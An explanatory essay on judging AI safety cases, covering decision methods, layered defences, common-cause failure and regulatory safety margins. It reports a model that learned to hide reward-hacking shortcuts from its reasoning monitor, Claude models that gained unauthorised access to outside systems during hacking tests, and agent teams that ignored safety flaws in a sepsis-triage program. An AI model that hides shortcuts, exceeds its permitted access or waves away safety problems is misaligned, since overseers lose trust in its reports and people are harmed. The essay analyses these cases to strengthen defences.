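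According to RAND's summary, Jackson and Frelinger's 2025 report on preparing for AI disasters explores what would have to be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Stating these conditions is more useful to a finance ministry than claiming that resilience is valuable in general, because officials can argue about whether the conditions hold.

Expected value can also support heavy spending on AI safety. The economist Charles Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% chance of an existential disaster would justify economically large measures. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, for instance, removing a 1% chance that everyone dies is worth $100,000 per person, and removing a hundredth of that risk is worth $1,000. This reasoning limits what a government should spend on a measure, but it requires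 estimates of the risk and of how much the measure would reduce it. It favours general measures over specific ones only if the general ones remove more risk for the same money.

General and specific measures don't always compete for the same budget. Many of Jackson's recommendations are for firms that use AI rather than develop it. A power company that keeps its manual controls takes no money from a developer's safety research, although it may have less to spend on protecting its own network from hackers.

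## Do generic defences justify deploying an AI system?

A power company that keeps its manual controls will suffer less if an AI system fails. Somebody still has to decide whether to deploy the system, that is, to release it or put it to work. A developer who has added generic defences might argue for deployment like this:

1. The list of hazards is incomplete.
2. Of the available options, deployment with generic defences meets the requirement over the widest range of conditions.
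3. Deployment with generic defences is therefore acceptable.

The first premise is almost certainly true of any frontier model, but it supports caution as much as deployment. Developers who don't know all the ways a model can fail have reason to add generic defences, but also to doubt that those defences are enough. An incomplete list also makes the second premise hard to check, because developers can count only the conditions somebody thought to include.

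### The best option may still be unacceptable

Robust decision making, info-gap theory and expected value are mainly ways of comparing options, but a safety case has to show that one option is safe enough, however bad the alternatives are.

Suppose the operator can accept a loss of at most 40 million. In the loss table, the generic defence meets this requirement in three of the four states, and the targeted and mixed defences meet it in two each, so robust satisficing ranks the generic defence first. But even with the generic defence, the operator would lose 45 million if the unlisted hazard struck, 5 million more than it can accept.

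The argument therefore depends on the further premise that the highest-ranked option is always good enough. That premise is false, because the most seaworthy of three leaking ferries may still be unfit to carry passengers.

A developer can sometimes repair the argument by showing that the risk of deployment is acceptable, without comparing deployment to other options. If a bank's daily cap and a weekly check limit an agent's wrong payments to $70,000 whatever their cause, and the company can afford to lose $70,000, then the risk from those payments is acceptable. But the company needs a similar limit for every other serious type of harm, such as a leak of salaries. That is feasible for an agent with a few permissions, but much harder for a general-purpose model with millions of users, because the developer doesn't control what those users connect it to.

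Info-gap users can also turn a ranking into a standard for acceptance by setting a minimum robustness score, but they then have to justify that minimum.

A safety case also has to persuade someone who doesn't already believe the conclusion. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. A reader could accept this criticism of the argument and still think that the risk was low.

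### Adding the option not to deploy

The operator deploys the system in all three rows of its table. Suppose the operator could instead have staff do the work by hand, at a cost of 15 million in every state.

| Option | No failure | Listed hazard A | Listed hazard B | Unlisted hazard | States with a loss of at most 40 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted defence | 1 | 5 | 80 | 100 | 2 | 85 |
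| Generic defence | 6 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 3 | 30 |
| Mixed defence | 4 | 18 | 55 | 65 | 2 | 50 |
| No deployment | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 14 |

Not deploying now has the best worst case, the smallest maximum regret and the most states within the limit, so the second premise is false. The same will be true wherever not deploying brings a steady loss below the limit. A developer who sets only a loss limit and then looks for the most robust option will usually find that the most robust option is not to deploy.

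The developer could also require some benefit. If the loss must not exceed 10 million, not deploying fails in every state and the targeted defence succeeds in two. A small change in the requirement can therefore lead to deployment with the targeted defence, which does worst against surprises.

Expected value gives a less extreme answer. With the chances of hazards A and B used earlier, the generic defence has the lowest expected loss if the chance of an unlisted hazard is between about 11% and 17.6%. Above that range, the operator should keep the work manual. If manual work cost less than about 12.6 million, the generic defence would never be the best choice, because whenever an unlisted hazard was likely enough to make it better than the other defences, manual work would be better still.

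A defender of deployment can fairly object that manual work has unlisted hazards too. Clerks make mistakes and commit fraud, and a hospital that rejects a diagnostic system will still miss some tumours. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point about the alternatives to nuclear power. If the unlisted hazard would also cost 45 million under manual work, the generic defence has a lower expected loss than manual work, however likely the hazard is. But most companies have decades of experience with clerks and very little with AI agents, so they have probably already encountered a larger share of the hazards of manual work than of AI agents.

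Delaying deployment is often a better alternative than refusing to deploy. If the chance of an unlisted hazard is 15% a year, three more months of manual work would cost the operator only about $240,000 more on average than deploying the generic defence immediately. If testing during those months reduced the damage from an unlisted hazard from $45 million to $30 million, it would save an average of $2.25 million a year afterwards. A delay has this benefit only if people use it to learn something or improve the defences.

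Developers do have the option of waiting. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, to improve safety after a series of incidents. The case for waiting is weaker if a less careful competitor would deploy a system instead. A developer who makes this argument needs evidence that the competitor would do so and that its system would be more dangerous.

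### Who sets the requirement

Developers largely choose the level of risk at which they will stop. Mengesha says their policies firmly commit them to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, but notes that Anthropic allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without the required ones. A later version of Anthropic's policy is looser. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that it drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

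The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. However, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

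A company may have good reason to change a threshold as people learn more about what a dangerous capability looks like. But when the same company sets the threshold, tests the model and profits from its release, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient for the company.

A company's own requirement may also be too lax for everyone else. A firm with assets of 50 million can lose at most 50 million, so an accident that costs 10 billion is no worse for its owners than one that costs 100 million, and the public bears the rest. Liability insurance could correct some of this, but only up to the amount insurers will cover.

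Regulators can set the limit instead, as the NRC did when it told nuclear plants which functions they had to preserve in a blackout. Robust satisficing is more convincing with such a limit, because the people who would suffer the harm have had some say in it through their government. The developer can then choose freely among the options that meet the limit.

### Three layers and one common cause

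Developers seldom rely on a single defence. Suppose a company protects its accounts with a filter for hidden instructions, a program that reads the agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and staff who approve the agent's changes. Each layer misses 10% of harmful actions. If the layers fail independently, all three miss the same action with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

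Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause defeats all three layers, although each layer still misses only 10% of cases overall. The chance that all three fail is then about 5%, which is 50 times the 0.1% chance if they failed independently. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The table shows what the company could gain from further measures.

| Layers | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
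| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a common cause in 5% of cases | 5.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same weakness | 5.0% |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth layer that misses 10% | 0.5% |
| The same three, with the common cause in 2.5% of cases | 2.5% |

A fourth layer adds almost nothing if it shares the weakness, but even a mediocre one reduces the risk by nine-tenths if it doesn't. The company should therefore first ask how a new layer could fail along with the old ones, and then how well it works alone.

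Testing each layer separately can't reveal a shared weakness, because each would miss 10% of harmful actions either way. The company would have to test all three together. If it tried 60 harmful actions and the layers never all failed, it could rule out a joint failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. But this works only if the common cause appears in the tests as often as in real use, and a cause nobody has thought of might not appear at all.

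### A training error that hid a model's shortcuts

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the most general defences developers have. A model that plans to delete a file may write down the plan first, whether it has misunderstood its instructions or an attacker has hijacked it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened this defence in one training run. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

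The model learned to mention its shortcuts less. According to a passage of Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

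In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, so the figures may not apply to a full-sized model.

Such an error could weaken two of a company's three layers of defence at once. The program that reads the agent's reasoning would raise fewer alarms, and staff who look hardest at the changes it flags would check the others less closely. They might even take the drop in alarms as a sign that the agent had become safer.

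Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. Other developers may have made similar mistakes. If developers use similar training methods, a company that uses one developer's model to monitor another's may find the two models less independent than it expects.

Google found the error, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run. Developers can now add this cause to their lists and check for it. The example therefore supports keeping the defence without treating it as independent of how developers trained the model.

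### Teams of agents that check less

Companies can also try to make an agent safer by having other agents check its work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of AI agents acts as safely as one agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. The instructions stated that a missed case would be fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. A program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of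 the sepsis cases.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so testing one agent or one task doesn't let a developer predict how a team will behave.

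Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program for safety problems. When they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. If nine agents each had an independent one-in-two chance of testing the whole program, it would go untested in only about one run in 500. That figure no longer holds if each agent checks less because the others are there.

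Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to check the whole system for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and appoint one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. With both measures, teams behaved about as safely as single agents.

The study used only Anthropic's models and tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gap may be smaller where the two don't conflict. Its result gives some support to generic defences, because a safety lead doesn't need to know in advance which part of a program will fail, and one agent with clear responsibility helped more than several extra rounds of review.

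### When people switch off one layer because they trust another

People's decisions can also remove several layers at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

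The models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. This is normal for such tests, and reasonable if the models can't reach anything real. But it meant that after one error, the only protection left was the models' own restraint, and falsely telling them they were in a simulation may have weakened that too. The *Titanic*'s owners made a similar mistake when they relied on the ship's watertight compartments and carried too few lifeboats.

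In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, then found a fourth after noticing a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

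A layer of defence can be missing for a long time before anyone notices. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. A company whose safety case relies on several layers should therefore keep checking that each one is running.

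Defenders of generic measures can answer all these examples by choosing layers that work in different ways. For example, a bank can refuse payments above a daily total without reading the agent's reasoning or using the same AI model, and the cap applies whether or not the agent believes it is in a simulation. A training error couldn't raise the cap, although an attacker with a manager's stolen password could. Engineers can't prove that two layers have no common weaknesses, but they can remove any they find.

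### Attackers and models that change after the assessment

Maximin assumes a hostile opponent. This is an odd assumption about the weather, but it is a fair description of someone trying to steal money, who will look for the weakest part of a system. Worst-case reasoning is therefore more suitable for attacks than for storms.

For example, suppose staff skim the agent's work on days when it makes between 50 and 60 changes, and ordinary work falls in that range on 1% of days. An attacker who knows about this weakness and can influence the workload will arrange for 55 changes on the day of the theft, so the company can't use the 1% to estimate how often theft will succeed.

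Info-gap theory's measure has a use that its critics' examples obscure. When an attacker can influence the rate of events, the distance to the nearest failure measures how much effort the attacker needs. Option R scored low because it fails between 1.5 and 1.6 events a year. That score may be misleading if the rate comes from chance, but an attacker who can push the rate to anything up to 2 can choose 1.55 and defeat option R, while the generic defence will hold.

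The central estimate is the weaker part of the analysis. Attackers learn to get round filters, models become more capable and their users give them more to do, so last year's logs may be of little use for predicting next year's rate of harm.

A growing event rate quickly uses up a defence's safety margin. With a loss limit of 20 million, the targeted defence tolerates 2.11 events a year and the generic defence tolerates 3. If the rate started at one a year and doubled every six months, it would pass the targeted defence's tolerance after about six and a half months and the generic defence's after about nine and a half. The generic defence's robustness score is almost twice as high, but it would give the operator only three more months.

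Analysts who use expected value can include the growth of AI capabilities in their forecasts, and RDM analysts can vary its speed. Both approaches improve on a fixed estimate, but neither helps much if nobody knows roughly how fast or how far capabilities will grow. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over months, partly because researchers have no settled way to measure it.

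Worst-case reasoning alone can't determine whether generic defences justify deployment, because the worst case for a sufficiently capable system has no obvious limit. Strict maximin would rule out deploying any such system, whatever its defences, so a developer has to argue that the system is unable to cause certain outcomes.

At present that argument relies heavily on what models can't do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. They thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".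 They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report.

Limited capability is a very general defence. A model that can't plan an attack over several weeks won't carry one out, whether its motive comes from a training error, a user or something nobody has considered. But the next model may be able to, and a more capable model may also be better at deceiving the program that reads its reasoning and the staff who approve its work. Growth in capability is a common cause that could weaken every layer of defence that depends on outwitting the model.

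The margin is also becoming harder to measure. According to the same blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but is less confident in it, because its models now score near the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests can no longer show how much more the models can do.

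Developers and their customers can respond by giving a safety case an expiry date and repeating the analysis whenever the model changes. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work near people. They examine the risk that the agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. They raise three problems of timing: people may respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent's capabilities may grow while the safety case is in force, and some of its code will already be in robots sold to customers. Withdrawing the agent would not remove that code, so an expiry date is most useful where withdrawing the system would also stop the harm.

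### Safety margins in the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) applies the idea of a safety margin to AI models. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, to be acceptable. Showing that deployment is better than the alternatives would not be enough to meet this standard.

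When developers decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, safeguards that people get round, and changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that improves after the assessment. For example, a developer who considers a model too dangerous once it can complete 50% of the tasks in a hacking test might set its limit at 30%.

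The developer must choose a margin appropriate to the risk. Bridge engineers could base their safety factors on long experience with similar bridges, but AI developers have no comparable record. A margin of 20 percentage points might cover years of progress or only a few months. The margin also protects only against errors that affect what the test measures. A model could stay well below 30% on the hacking test and still cause harm by giving thousands of people the same bad medical advice.

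The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a process to look for other risks. This should lengthen their lists, but a developer can set a margin for a particular risk only after identifying it.

### How developers treat risks they have not anticipated

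Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same four areas of risk. It also has a chapter on more general layers of protection, including the model's training, safeguards that operate while it runs, and monitoring after launch. Google's 2025 description of its safety framework ties stricter protections to thresholds for particular capabilities, and an unlisted hazard has no such threshold. The general layers may still limit the harm from such a hazard, but the framework as described would not require Google to strengthen them before the hazard appeared.

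Anthropic's August *Risk Report* addresses the problem more directly. It includes a separate claim that the company's threat modelling, the work of listing how harm could occur, is sufficient. This is useful because many safety cases leave that assumption unstated, and stating it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

The report also covers severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect and that affects a model's behaviour widely. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely", but thinks that if such misalignment did exist, its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose these phrases mean a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm. The defences then reduce the risk from 2% to 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4), a factor of two and a half, so most of the reassurance comes from the belief that hidden misalignment is unlikely.

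That argument may be reasonable, because evidence from training and testing can make hidden misalignment less likely. But a developer who relies on that evidence is no longer deploying a model mainly because of its generic defences. If the 2% were really 20%, the same defences would leave a risk of 8%.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a deployment should write down what they don't understand about the system and whether it matters. For example, an approver might write that nobody knows how the agent behaves when it makes more than 60 changes a day, but that this doesn't matter because software limits it to 60. Such a record can show which defences the approver is counting on if an unlisted hazard occurs, though it can't name that hazard. The researchers have tried the method on only two scenarios and have not yet given anyone its tests of understanding.

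They also found that companies buying AI would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers don't currently provide. A company that wants to use an agent in its accounts system therefore has to base most of its own safety case on things it controls, such as the agent's permissions, the limit on payments and the time needed to restore the accounts from a backup.
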